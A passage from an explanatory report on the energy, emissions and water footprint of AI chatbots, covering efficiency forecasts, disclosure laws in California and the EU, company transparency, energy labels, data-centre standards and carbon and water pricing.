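| Ten billion queries a day | Present efficiency | Improved efficiency |
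|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 2.7 TWh a year | 1.2 TWh a year |
| One in ten long | 6.2 TWh a year | 2.9 TWh a year |

Even the highest of these totals is small next to the 42 TWh that Google's data centres used in 2025. Consumer chat would approach that figure only if people sent many more queries or if a much larger share of queries were long.

Past forecasts also give the optimists some support. Oviedo and colleagues cite a 1999 forecast that the internet could use half of all US electricity by 2010, whereas data centres actually used around 2%. This comparison slightly favours the optimists, because the internet also includes networks and people's own computers. A 2015 projection had data centres using 8,000 TWh a year by 2030, over a quarter of the world's electricity. Oviedo and colleagues give the current expectation as 600 to 800 TWh. The old forecasts failed because they assumed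 rapid growth in use without equally rapid gains in efficiency. Multiplying today's energy per query by a future number of queries repeats the mistake.

### Longer answers and larger models

The forecasts could be wrong in the other direction if each request keeps growing. In the table above, improved efficiency saves 1.5 TWh a year when every query is ordinary. If one query in twelve became long, that saving would disappear, even if the number of queries stayed the same.

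Token use also continues to grow after a saving has been made. If it kept growing 6.7-fold a year, it would cancel an eightfold saving in about 13 months and a 20-fold saving in about 19. That pace can't last for many years, but less than two years of it would cancel the savings that Oviedo and colleagues foresee.

Business use is shifting towards more energy-intensive tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, coding agents and general-purpose agents dominated the largest applications on OpenRouter by 2026. One agent task can use as much electricity as dozens or even hundreds of chat answers.

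Customers also use some of the efficiency gains to move to better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching GPT-4's quality fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025, as they moved to more capable models. Price is only a loose guide to energy use, because it includes profit and the cost of chips. Still, if customers had kept using models of the same quality, they would have paid far less per token and probably used far less electricity per token.

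*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues that reasoning models have removed a natural limit on demand for computing. In the past, a given task needed only so much computing, so greater efficiency could reduce the total. A reasoning model can often use extra computing to produce a better answer, so there is always a use for the computing that efficiency saves.

This is the strongest reason to doubt that the pattern of the 2000s and 2010s will repeat, but it probably applies more to research and programming than to everyday chat. Oviedo and colleagues note that the benefit of more reasoning often shrinks beyond a certain point. A recipe doesn't improve much after ten minutes of reasoning, and few people would wait that long. If companies match the amount of reasoning to the question, electricity use for ordinary chat could level off while agents and research keep using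 more.

Data centres' total electricity use is still forecast to rise. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that it would grow from about 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, or 15% a year, and that the electricity used by AI servers would grow by 30% a year (*Position* reports both growth rates). Google's 38% growth in 2025 was faster than either. The projected 945 TWh is less than an eighth of the 2015 forecast for the same year, but well above the 600 to 800 TWh that Oviedo and colleagues cite as evidence that efficiency is limiting demand.

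## What must AI companies disclose, and what have they disclosed?

Google's data centres used 38% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase came from Gemini, and no law requires Google to disclose this. By late 2026, large AI companies had to report some of their greenhouse gas emissions in California and keep some energy records for regulators in the European Union. Neither requirement leads to published figures for individual chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have published no emissions totals.

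### California's emissions law

The most demanding American rule is SB 253, a California law for US companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) puts their number at about 2,500, including the big AI companies. It makes no difference whether a company's shares are publicly traded, and emissions outside California count too. The law uses the GHG Protocol's three categories:

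- Scope 1 is emissions from sources that the company owns or controls, such as its gas turbines.
- Scope 2 is emissions from the electricity, heating and cooling that it buys.
- Scope 3 is all the other emissions along its supply chain and from the use of its products.

The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on 10 November 2026, and Scope 3 reports in 2027. The day before the deadline, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on a challenge by business groups. The groups argued that the law forces companies to speak, which the First Amendment restricts.

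American courts give governments more room to compel commercial speech than other speech, so the outcome depended on whether each report counted as commercial. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that investors can use. The court also accepted studies finding that mandatory reporting of this kind cut emissions by about 7% to 8%, and it let the November deadline stand.

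The Scope 3 reporting requirement failed the stricter test. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that a company would have to collect Scope 3 data from its suppliers or estimate it from industry averages. The judges thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the requirement when California could instead encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates. They also found no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

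The ruling is preliminary, and a lower court must now decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, California will probably be unable to enforce any part of the law.

### A company that rents its computers

The line between Scope 2 and Scope 3 matters more for chatbot companies than for most others. Google owns the data centres that run Gemini and buys their electricity, so the emissions from that electricity fall under its Scope 2. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*, point out that both could choose to class the emissions from rented computers as Scope 3.

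| Arrangement | In the chatbot company's report | In another company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Google runs Gemini on its own computers | Scope 2 | – |
| OpenAI rents computers from Microsoft | Possibly Scope 3 | Microsoft's Scope 2 |
| Anthropic rents computers in Memphis that run on SpaceX's gas turbines | Possibly Scope 3 | SpaceX's Scope 1, for turbines it controls |

Microsoft still has to report the emissions under this arrangement, but its total also includes its other customers and its own products, so a reader can't tell how much is due to OpenAI. OpenAI's own Scope 1 and 2 figures might cover little more than its offices.

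OpenAI's capacity averaged about 1.25 gigawatts in 2025. If it ran at 70% to 100% of full power, with emissions at the US grid's average rate, it would have caused roughly 2.6 to 3.7 million tonnes of emissions. Google's purchased electricity caused 15.1 million tonnes by the same location-based method.

The court's reasoning also fits these companies poorly. The court described Scope 3 as "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain", which fairly describes a supermarket's thousands of suppliers. But a chatbot company rents computing from a handful of data-centre operators, each with an electricity meter. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already offer their cloud customers tools that estimate the emissions from what they rent. A narrower law covering only rented computing might therefore stand a better chance in court, although no judge has considered one.

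### What OpenAI and Anthropic filed

By early December 2026, neither company's emissions seemed to be public. It isn't clear whether they sent any figures to California, and the first-year rules did not require every company to have any.

The California Air Resources Board's official guidance, *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026), allowed companies to report whatever data they already had. A company that wasn't collecting emissions data in December 2024, and had no plans to, could instead send a "statement of non-reporting" on its letterhead. The board also accepted unaudited figures and let companies choose the source of the emission rate for purchased electricity. These concessions apply only to 2026.

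The regulator moved the deadline from August to November, according to Deloitte's *California Climate Legislation Update*. The regulation took effect on 12 October, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026), so companies had only four weeks before the new deadline.

Both AI companies had said in August that they were preparing. Anthropic told Raimonde and Maxwell that it was measuring its footprint with Watershed, a carbon-accounting company, and OpenAI said it was coordinating with its data-centre partners. Neither had then published a sustainability report or made a net-zero pledge. Both were also getting ready to sell shares to the public, a point at which companies used to make environmental promises. In November, Worland (2026) reported in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* that Anthropic was relying on gas for its upcoming data centres and saying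 little about the effect on the climate.

In early December, two campaign groups, ClientEarth and Leitmotiv, filed a complaint about OpenAI's lack of disclosure with independent experts who report to the UN Human Rights Council. Nowak and van Veen (2026), two of the people behind the complaint, say in *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue* that they found no information from OpenAI on its global sustainability impacts. They have an interest in saying so, but OpenAI could refute them by publishing a figure. OpenAI replied that it works with partners that prioritise clean energy, according to Bot Mutiny's *ClientEarth and Leitmotiv File UN Complaint Over OpenAI Emissions, WIRED Reports* (2026). The experts can send the company a letter asking for answers.

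The complaint contains an outside estimate of emissions that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026) gives 115.78 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent for 2026 to 2030, including data-centre construction and chips. News reports of "127 million tons" appear to give the same figure in American short tons. Leitmotiv compares this five-year total with a single year of combined emissions from Norway and Ireland, but the yearly average for OpenAI is about 23 million tonnes.

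That average is many times the emissions that OpenAI's electricity use could have caused in 2025, so the estimate depends on very fast growth. Such growth is conceivable, since OpenAI's capacity tripled in each of the last two years. A Leitmotiv co-founder thinks the estimate could be too low because it leaves out data centres' own gas plants. Either way, it is a poor guide to ChatGPT's emissions. Even the highest estimate of the electricity used for ChatGPT's answers in mid-2026, 2.67 TWh a year, would mean about 0.9 million tonnes of emissions at the average US rate, or 4% of Leitmotiv's yearly figure.

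### Energy records under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to keep technical documentation for each general-purpose AI model they offer in the EU, including the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A company that hasn't measured the energy may estimate it from the amount of computing used. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones.

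The public doesn't see this documentation, but the company has to show it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities if they ask. The Act also requires companies to give information to businesses that build products on their models, but that information doesn't have to include energy use.

The Act doesn't specify whether a model's energy consumption means training, inference or both. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025 to help companies comply, covers both. Companies that follow the code report the energy used for training in megawatt-hours. For inference, they report only how many calculations the model performs in a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. The code's stated reason is that the electricity used also depends on things other than the model.

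A regulator would need to know how many queries share a chip and how many servers sit idle, but the number of calculations doesn't show either. Epoch AI assumed that the chips behind GPT-4o run at about 10% of full speed. A company whose chips ran at full speed could report the same number of calculations and use a tenth of the electricity. The form also has no place for the number of queries, so even the AI Office couldn't use it to calculate a chatbot's yearly total.

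### Europe's data-centre reports

A separate law, the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, requires data centres in the EU whose computers can draw at least 500 kilowatts to report every year to a European database. They report their electricity and water use, their share of renewable energy and how much waste heat they reuse. The Commission publishes totals for countries and for the EU but keeps the figures for individual data centres confidential. Leitmotiv says that industry lobbying helped keep these figures from the public.

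Publishing the figures for individual data centres would help people who live nearby more than people studying chatbots. One data centre may serve hundreds of companies, and a question typed in Paris may be answered in Virginia, where the EU directive doesn't apply.

The EU's broader rule on company reporting, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, should eventually fill part of California's gap. Raimonde and Maxwell expect it to make OpenAI and Anthropic report all their emissions, including Scope 3, by 2029. They warn that this may not happen, because the EU has already narrowed and postponed the directive under pressure from the Trump administration.

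### Federal rules in the United States

The federal government asks for less than California does. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, has moved to scrap its climate disclosure rules. Brookings' *As energy demands for AI increase, so should company transparency* (2025) describes a 2024 Senate bill under which the Environmental Protection Agency would have studied AI's impact and a standards institute would have helped to set up a reporting system. Reporting would have been voluntary even then. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, set out six policy options, one of which was to encourage developers to share details of the infrastructure behind their models. (Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Meta, and says so in the article.)

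### What the largest companies publish voluntarily

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all report emissions and have net-zero goals, but what else they report varies widely. In mid-2026, for *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test*, Axios asked Alex de Vries-Gao, the researcher behind the 2.9 Wh estimate for ChatGPT, to compare their latest reports. He ranked the companies by how much they disclose, not how well they perform.

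| Company | Rank for transparency | Strong points | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1 | Detailed energy-efficiency figures; the only one to report water used to generate its electricity | 2026 report not yet out at the time |
| Google | 2 (tied) | Detailed energy-efficiency figures | No company-wide figure for water efficiency |
| Microsoft | 2 (tied) | Water and power figures for individual data-centre locations, new in 2026 | No water used to generate its electricity |
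| Amazon | 4 | Best reported water efficiency | Doesn't say how much electricity it uses |

Selective reporting can flatter a company. Amazon, for example, has the best water-efficiency figure of the four but reports the fewest measures, so outsiders can't check whether it saves water by using more electricity for cooling.

The biggest gap in disclosure is the water used at power plants. De Vries-Gao calculated from Meta's 2025 figures that generating the company's electricity took about 24 times as much water as its data centres used directly. He doesn't know whether that ratio holds elsewhere, and it probably doesn't. For a Gemini prompt on an average US grid, power plants would use only three to five times as much water as cooling. The ratio can be high because a company uses little water on site. Peter Gleick, who co-founded a water research institute, told Axios that holding companies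 responsible for power plants' water is "probably not totally fair", though he thinks the question could push them towards wind and solar power.

Disclosure is rarer among AI developers as a group. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score companies on what they reveal about their leading models, covered 13 companies in its 2025 edition. Ten disclosed none of the key environmental information (energy use, carbon emissions and water use). Google and Mistral were among the ten even though both had published figures for single answers, probably because companies are scored on one flagship model each, while Google's figure describes the Gemini app and Mistral's study covers an older model.

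### Why a company's total hides its chatbot

Eric Masanet, a data-centre researcher, told Marketplace that corporate sustainability reports have "no line item for AI". Even if they had one, it would cover search, advertising, business customers and research as well as chatbots.

At Google's median energy per prompt, a billion Gemini prompts a day would account for 0.2% of the electricity that its data centres used in 2025. Doubling the number of prompts would add another 0.2% to the company's total, far too little to notice in a year when that total grew by 38%. A fall in the energy per prompt would be just as hard to see in the total.

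A total from OpenAI or Anthropic would be more informative, provided it included rented computers, because almost everything these companies run is AI. It would give an upper limit for the chatbot, but it would also include model development, coding agents and the work of paying developers. For OpenAI, those other uses probably take most of the electricity.

Outsiders fill the gap with assumptions. Pachot and Petit (2026), in *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts*, estimate the energy of 41 models by scaling a single number, Google's 0.24 Wh, with this formula:

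**energy per request = 0.24 Wh × (effective active parameters ÷ 180 billion)^0.95 × (weighted tokens ÷ 1,990)^0.92**

"Effective" means that they adjust the number of active parameters for features such as how much text the model can handle. They count each output token as 1.8 input tokens, so a 1,000-token prompt and a 550-token answer come to 1,990 weighted tokens. The 180 billion is their assumption about the size of Google's model. Google has published neither the model's size nor the length of a typical prompt and answer. If the model had 90 billion active parameters, all the estimates scaled from it would be 1.9 times as high. If the typical prompt and answer were also half as long, the estimates would be about 3.7 times as high.

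The results range from 0.0056 Wh for a very small model to almost 3 Wh for Claude Opus 4.1. The result for GPT-5.2 is 2.79 Wh, which by this formula implies about 2.4 trillion effective active parameters. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether that is close. Pachot and Petit acknowledge this and call the method a screening tool. They publish every assumption so that others can challenge it, which is about as much as anyone can do without the companies' data.

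### What a usable disclosure would contain

A useful disclosure would let an outsider calculate a chatbot's yearly footprint and compare it with the previous year's. The table lists the information this requires and the closest any company has come to disclosing it.

| Item | Why it is needed | Closest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of queries, by type | Turns the energy per query into a total | OpenAI's daily messages for mid-2025 |
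| Mean energy per query, with the spread from light to heavy queries | The mean gives the total, and the spread shows how much comes from long queries | Google's median; Altman's "average", without a method |
| Measurement boundary | Idle machines, cooling and development can change the result severalfold | Google's description of its boundary |
| Where the computers are | Emissions and water stress depend on the place | Microsoft's data for its sites, not divided by product |
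| Emissions by both methods | Separates purchases of clean power from the grid's actual mix | Both totals for Google as a whole |
| Water on site and at power plants | Cooling choices shift water use from one to the other | Both figures for Meta as a whole |

The most important figures for a company to disclose are its chatbot's total electricity use and number of queries. Dividing the first by the second gives the mean electricity per query, which reflects the heavy queries that a median can conceal. Google must already have these figures, or something very close to them, because it needed them to calculate its median.

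Reporting the mean energy per query without the total can mislead as badly as reporting the median. Suppose a chatbot answers a billion queries a day at 1 Wh each, and the company then adds a billion short, automatic summaries a day at 0.1 Wh each. The mean falls by 45%, from 1 Wh to 0.55 Wh, while daily electricity use rises by 10%.

Energy for developing models should appear as a separate yearly figure, not as a share of each query.

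### Standards for measuring

Maura Hodge of the accounting firm KPMG told Raimonde and Maxwell that companies have no standardised way to measure the emissions of AI. The main unsettled points are how to allocate the emissions from training a model and from making the hardware.

One general standard for software comes close. ISO/IEC 21031, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, defines a score called software carbon intensity:

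**score = (energy × carbon per unit of energy + embodied emissions) ÷ number of units of use**

The standard uses location-based emission rates, so buying clean-power certificates doesn't improve the score. For the median Gemini prompt, with one prompt as the unit, the score would be the location-based total of about 0.09 grams, not the 0.03 grams that Google advertises. The standard's weakness is that companies can choose different units, and emissions per prompt can't be compared directly with emissions per user or per thousand tokens. An AI version would have to specify both the unit and the boundary.

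The most influential work under way is the GHG Protocol's revision of its rules, since both California's law and the companies' own reports rely on its categories. Heatmap describes the revision as a response to critics who say the current rules enable greenwashing. The revision won't be finished until late 2028.

The United Nations began an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative in mid-2026. Secretary-General António Guterres has called on technology companies to publish the full carbon, water and land footprint of their data centres, but the UN has no means of enforcing this request.

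### Trade secrets and misleading comparisons

Few companies argue openly against disclosure. Those that resist it do so mainly by leaving information out. Amazon discloses the least of the four, but its chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, told Axios that all companies building data centres should disclose their footprints and that she would love to see one common standard. Marketplace's *California tries to track AI's environmental impact* (2026) says that many companies guard environmental information "like a trade secret".

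AI companies have some reason to withhold energy data. A rival who knew the energy per query and the type of chip could roughly estimate the model's size and the cost of producing an answer. Boris Gamazaychikov of the Sustainable AI Group told Axios that companies are reluctant to share because they have competitors and shareholders.

That is a good reason to keep the details of each model private, but a weak reason to withhold a yearly total for the whole chatbot. The total combines many models, and the company would have replaced some of them by the time it came out. Companies also disclose sensitive numbers when it helps them. OpenAI has told investors how many gigawatts of computing it has, and Google announces how many tokens it processes each month. A competitor could learn at least as much from either number as from the chatbot's electricity use. If some details are sensitive, an auditor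 could check them in confidence and publish only the totals.

The fear of misleading comparisons is more reasonable. Google says it doesn't publish a company-wide figure for water efficiency because a global average would hide that it chooses cooling to suit each place. The point is sound, but it supports publishing figures by location, as Microsoft has started to do. It may also matter that Google would rank last of the four companies on water efficiency, by de Vries-Gao's estimate.

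Comparisons of energy per query can also be unfair. A chatbot that people use for long research tasks will have a higher average than one they use for quick questions, even if its machines are more efficient. Publishing separate figures for each type of query would fix most of this problem. Misleading comparisons have spread even without company disclosures. The public has been left with the claim that writing an email with a chatbot uses a bottle of water, and with estimates for the same model that differ many times over.

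According to Masanet, the industry would rather talk about the emissions AI could save elsewhere, for example by making other businesses more efficient. He accepts that such savings are possible, but says nobody knows whether they will happen or be large enough to offset the data centres' emissions. Comparing the savings with those emissions would require footprint figures that the companies haven't published.

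Gamazaychikov expects business customers, such as consumer brands, to get more data from AI companies in the near future than regulators will. These customers have their own climate reports to write and can ask for data before they sign a contract, which gives them leverage that people who use a chatbot for free don't have.

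## Which policies could reduce the footprint?

Disclosing the footprint reduces it only if companies, governments or users act on the figures. Most policies change one or two of the five factors in the yearly total: users, queries per user, tokens per query, energy per token, and carbon or water per unit of energy.

### Showing users the energy

Energy information can persuade people to choose a smaller model, which uses less energy per token, or a quicker mode, which uses fewer tokens per query. Klesel and Messer (2026) tested this in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* with 365 people in the UK, recruited through a website for paid research participants. Each received £1 for about ten minutes.

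Participants chose between two versions of a fictional model called GREGALE, one with five stars for performance and one with three. The 192 people in the control group saw only the stars. The other 173 also saw an energy label like the EU's label for appliances, which gave the five-star version an F and the three-star version a B. Everyone then used their chosen version for a simple task and answered a questionnaire. They didn't know that both versions were the same model, GPT-4o mini.

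With the label, 39.3% chose the efficient version, compared with 4.7% without it. The label had more effect on people with strong environmental attitudes, but those attitudes made no clear difference when there was no label.

The unintended effect appeared afterwards. The table compares the two choices among the people who saw the label.

| Median | Chose the efficient version (68 people) | Chose the powerful version (105 people) |
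|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating | 5.33 | 6.00 |
| Quality rating | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Prompts sent | 4.5 | 4 |
| Tokens per prompt | 1,220 | 1,229 |

Klesel and Messer call the lower ratings a placebo effect, meaning that people thought they had used a weaker model because they expected one. That is plausible, but people picked their own version, so those who chose the efficient one may have been harder to please from the start. The researchers also looked for moral licensing, in which people feel free to indulge after doing something virtuous. They found no sign that users of the efficient version sent more or longer prompts, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

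If the efficient version used a tenth as much energy per query, raising its share from 4.7% to 39.3% would cut total electricity use by about a third. A real chatbot would probably save less, because the experiment involved one short task with nothing at stake, and dissatisfied users of a real chatbot can switch back.

Low-energy options may also be slower. In *When LLMs Slow Down*, Kim, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot with five "eco modes" and tested it with 89 computer science students in an ethics course. Students preferred the mildest mode to the default about 45% of the time, although it took 1.9 times as long per token. Fewer than 5% preferred the slowest, which took about ten times as long. Even the most environmentally minded students gave up on the slow modes, and 65% of all students said they were unlikely to use such a system regularly.

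The savings shown to the students were also unrealistic. The mildest eco mode supposedly saved 12 grams of carbon dioxide per query, compared with a default mode in which four GPUs served one query at a time. That saving is more than 60 times the emissions from a 0.42 Wh answer on an average grid. Most of it came from sending queries to a data centre on a cleaner grid. The slower modes relied mainly on larger batches, which commercial chatbots already use without asking users to choose them.

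*From Perception to Action* (Patkar, Rani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a very small trial. For five days, eleven people used a chatbot that offered three modes and showed the estimated energy of each reply. They chose the most efficient mode for 56% of their 278 prompts. The researchers estimated that the prompts used 165 Wh in total, 47% less than if every one had gone to the most powerful model. But without a control group, it is unclear how often these people would have chosen a smaller model anyway. The researchers also recruited participants from their own contacts, and the participants could easily guess the purpose of the study.

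The most powerful mode handled a quarter of the prompts and used 89% of the energy. Most of the remaining savings would therefore come from questions for which people least want a weaker model. Someone who dislikes the small model's answer might also ask the large one, and use more energy than if they had started with the large model.

In a survey of 77 people by Patkar and colleagues, 82% agreed that companies should be open about their chatbots' energy use, but only 39% said they would choose an efficient model if it performed worse. Chatbot companies have reason to be wary of any label that makes customers less satisfied with the same product.

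### Energy labels for models

The experiment used an invented label, but AI Energy Score already rates real models from one to five stars. According to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*, the scheme started with 166 models and ten tasks. For each task, it divides the range between the lowest and highest chip energy into five equal bands. It adds new models and recalculates the bands about every six months.

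Star ratings are easy to read but can hide large differences. On one leaderboard, AI Energy Score gives five stars to a model that uses 547 Wh per thousand queries and to another that uses 1,479 Wh. Every band is very wide because the model that uses the most energy on that leaderboard uses 12,791 Wh.

Stars from different dates aren't comparable either. One version of Llama 2 got one star in February 2025 for using 26 Wh per thousand queries, while a version of Gemma 3 got four stars that December for using 34 Wh. On another of the scheme's leaderboards, the same Gemma model used 11,811 Wh and got one star. A shopper would need to know both the date and the task to interpret the rating.

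The AI Energy Score rating doesn't measure the quality of a model's answers. Hugging Face tells users to check accuracy and speed separately, which is reasonable for a software developer but not for someone asking a chatbot for a recipe. Owners of closed models run the test on their own machines, upload the results and promise that the logs are accurate (AI Energy Score, *Submission Portal*). *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a report for the German Informatics Society, calls for independent verification to replace this kind of self-reporting, and for a mandatory life-cycle assessment before a company can release a model.

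Labels may have more influence on organisations than on individuals, because a large customer can require them in a contract. Hugging Face offers a sample clause requiring a supplier to provide its rating or detailed energy figures. A supplier that provides neither may be in breach of contract.

A single energy rating would mislead a customer such as a university about its total use. Garland and Heneghan modelled a university with 20,000 students and estimated that its AI use takes about 17 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. Multiplying a typical energy figure per prompt by the number of prompts would give less than a third of that, because a tenth of the requests use about 60% of the electricity and some prompts run the model several times. Garland and Heneghan recommend that suppliers publish figures for each type of task.

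### Standards for data centres

Data-centre standards lower energy per token by reducing the electricity used for cooling and other overhead, and they can also limit water use. The European Union has gone furthest with ratings. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July 2026 draft of the EU scheme. Every data centre that has to report to the European database would get a public label each year, starting by 15 August 2027, with separate grades from A to G for PUE and for water.

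An A for energy requires a PUE of 1.15 or less, and anything above 1.9 gets a G. For water, an A requires at most 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, and anything above one litre gets a G. Google's worldwide averages would earn an A for energy, with a PUE of 1.09, and a G for water, with 1.15 litres. These grades fairly reflect evaporative cooling, which saves electricity by using water, a tradeoff that a single combined grade would have hidden.

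The EU's rating scheme for data centres sets no minimum standards. The European Commission is consulting on them until 14 December 2026 and plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, according to Nordqvist's *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* (2026). The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026) says the standards would apply to existing data centres as well as new ones.

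Some countries already limit the PUE of data centres. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, requires data centres that open from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2, and older ones to reach 1.5 in 2027 and 1.3 in 2030. China's 2024 plan for the sector set a limit of 1.25 for new large data centres. In the United States, *Voters are Mad about Data Centers, One Policy Offers a Way Forward* (Laney, 2026) proposes building performance standards, which require owners to bring a building's energy use or emissions below a limit by a set date. Some cities and states already apply these standards to large buildings.

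Limiting PUE to 1.2 would save 23% of the electricity at a data centre with the industry's average of 1.56. It would save nothing at an average Google site, where even a perfect PUE of 1.0 would save only 8%. The biggest chatbots tend to run in large, modern data centres, so the savings would come mostly from other kinds of computing.

An efficiency improvement can even worsen a data centre's PUE. Suppose a data centre uses 100 units of electricity for computing and 25 for overhead, which gives it a PUE of 1.25 and a grade of B. New servers then do the same work with 60 units, and the overhead falls to 20. Total electricity use drops by 36%, but the PUE rises to 1.33, so the grade falls to C. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the EU scheme for ignoring the efficiency of computing equipment. The Commission has to consider adding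 a measure of that efficiency when it reviews the scheme in 2028.

The technology industry has a different complaint. The title of Peters (2026), *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, summarises the objection of the trade association CCIA. The objection has some merit, because a data centre in Seville needs more cooling than one in Stockholm. But that cooling does use more electricity and water, and a rating that shows this might lead a company to build in Stockholm.

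Standards don't limit how much computing takes place. The EU expects its data-centre capacity to grow from 12 gigawatts in 2025 to 28 in 2030. It also plans to make permits easier to get for efficient data centres, aiming to triple capacity within five to seven years, according to Jones Day's *Green data centers pioneering energy efficiency and sustainability in the EU* (2026). Even if every data centre in Europe cut its electricity per computation by a quarter, this growth would more than cancel the saving.

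### Standards for models and services

A limit on the energy a chatbot uses per answer would cover the efficiency of models and chips, which PUE does not measure. Appliance standards suggest such a limit could work. A new American refrigerator uses about a quarter of the electricity of one from the early 1970s, although it is larger, and efficiency standards account for much of the improvement. Minimum standards removed the least efficient products from the market, labels helped buyers find the most efficient ones, and governments tightened both as technology improved. The EU had to reset its appliance label in 2021 because so many products had reached the top grades.

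These standards depend on a way to check that two products provide the same service. Klesel and Messer point out that an old-fashioned light bulb needs about 75 watts to produce 1,000 lumens, while an LED needs about 11. Chatbots are harder to compare because two that answer the same question may differ in accuracy, detail and tone, and no unit like the lumen measures the quality of an answer.

*The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) suggests scoring models by energy per successful answer, with a check to keep poor models from ranking too high. Suppose one model uses 0.10 Wh per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another uses 0.15 Wh and succeeds nine times in ten. The first uses less energy per attempt but more per success, at 0.20 Wh compared with 0.17 Wh. This measure works for programming or arithmetic, where software can check the result, but is much less useful for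 requests such as advice about a difficult colleague.

Regulators would also have to choose the test questions. A test of short questions would miss reasoning and agents, which may use most of the electricity. If the test were fixed and public, companies would be tempted to tune their models for it, as carmakers did for years with fuel-economy tests. Changing the questions regularly would help, but it would make results from different years hard to compare.

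Any fixed limit would also become outdated quickly. If Google's figures are right, a limit set at the level of its median prompt in May 2024 would have been 33 times as high as the median a year later. EU legislation usually takes more than a year to pass. Japan's Top Runner programme for appliances offers a partial solution, because it bases future targets on the best products already on sale. But a limit based on the best small model could ban large models that do harder work, so regulators would need separate limits for different tasks.

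A standard for whole services looks premature, but one for a narrow task, such as summarising search results, would be more practical because millions of people get much the same product.

### Carbon prices

A carbon price of $190 a tonne, the US Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate of the damage from emissions, would add about 0.003 cents to the cost of a short answer. Pachot and Petit estimate that a request to Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most energy-intensive models they cover, causes 1.15 grams of emissions, which would add about 0.02 cents to its cost. These increases are too small for a subscriber paying $20 a month to notice, and people who use free chatbots wouldn't pay them.

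A carbon price would also add little to the chatbot company's costs. The $29 million of damage from the 383 GWh used to generate answers equals about 0.4% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025. A carbon price would therefore do little to reduce the number or length of queries.

A carbon price could matter a lot to whoever decides where to build a data centre and how to power it. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 GWh, which costs about $70 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table shows how much a carbon price would add to that bill if the company paid it on all the emissions.

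| Power source | Grams per kWh | Yearly cost at $50 a tonne | Yearly cost at $190 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss grid | 37 | $2 million | $6 million |
| Average US grid | 340 | $15 million | $57 million |
| Indian grid | 630 | $28 million | $105 million |
| Gas turbines like those in Southaven | 520–650 | $23–28 million | $87–108 million |

A carbon price of $190 a tonne would more than double the cost of electricity from the turbines, making wind, solar, batteries or a cleaner site much more attractive. The table uses average emissions, so it overstates the benefit of moving to a clean grid if a gas plant there burns more fuel to meet the extra demand.

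Carbon prices have worked in the power sector. Britain's helped push coal out of its electricity supply in the 2010s. Data centres, however, could move to places without a carbon price. Distance is a small obstacle, as Kim and colleagues assume that sending a query from the United States to Europe adds only 0.15 seconds. The EU charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel and cement, but not for the carbon emitted when a data centre abroad answers a chatbot query.

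Economists generally favour carbon prices because these let companies find the cheapest way to cut emissions, but voters are less supportive. In the survey by Patkar and colleagues, 31% supported payments to offset the emissions of AI and 44% opposed them.

### Water charges and electricity tariffs

Users wouldn't notice a water charge either, but data centre operators would. At Google's average of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, 100 megawatts of computing would use about a billion litres a year. That water would cost $2 million at $2 per thousand litres, or $20 million at a drought price ten times as high. At the higher price, dry cooling might well save operators money.

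If the water charge applied only at the data centre, however, part of the water use would move to power plants, as it did in the Michigan study of air cooling. A better charge would also cover power plants and rise with local water scarcity. There seems to be no study of how data centres respond to water prices.

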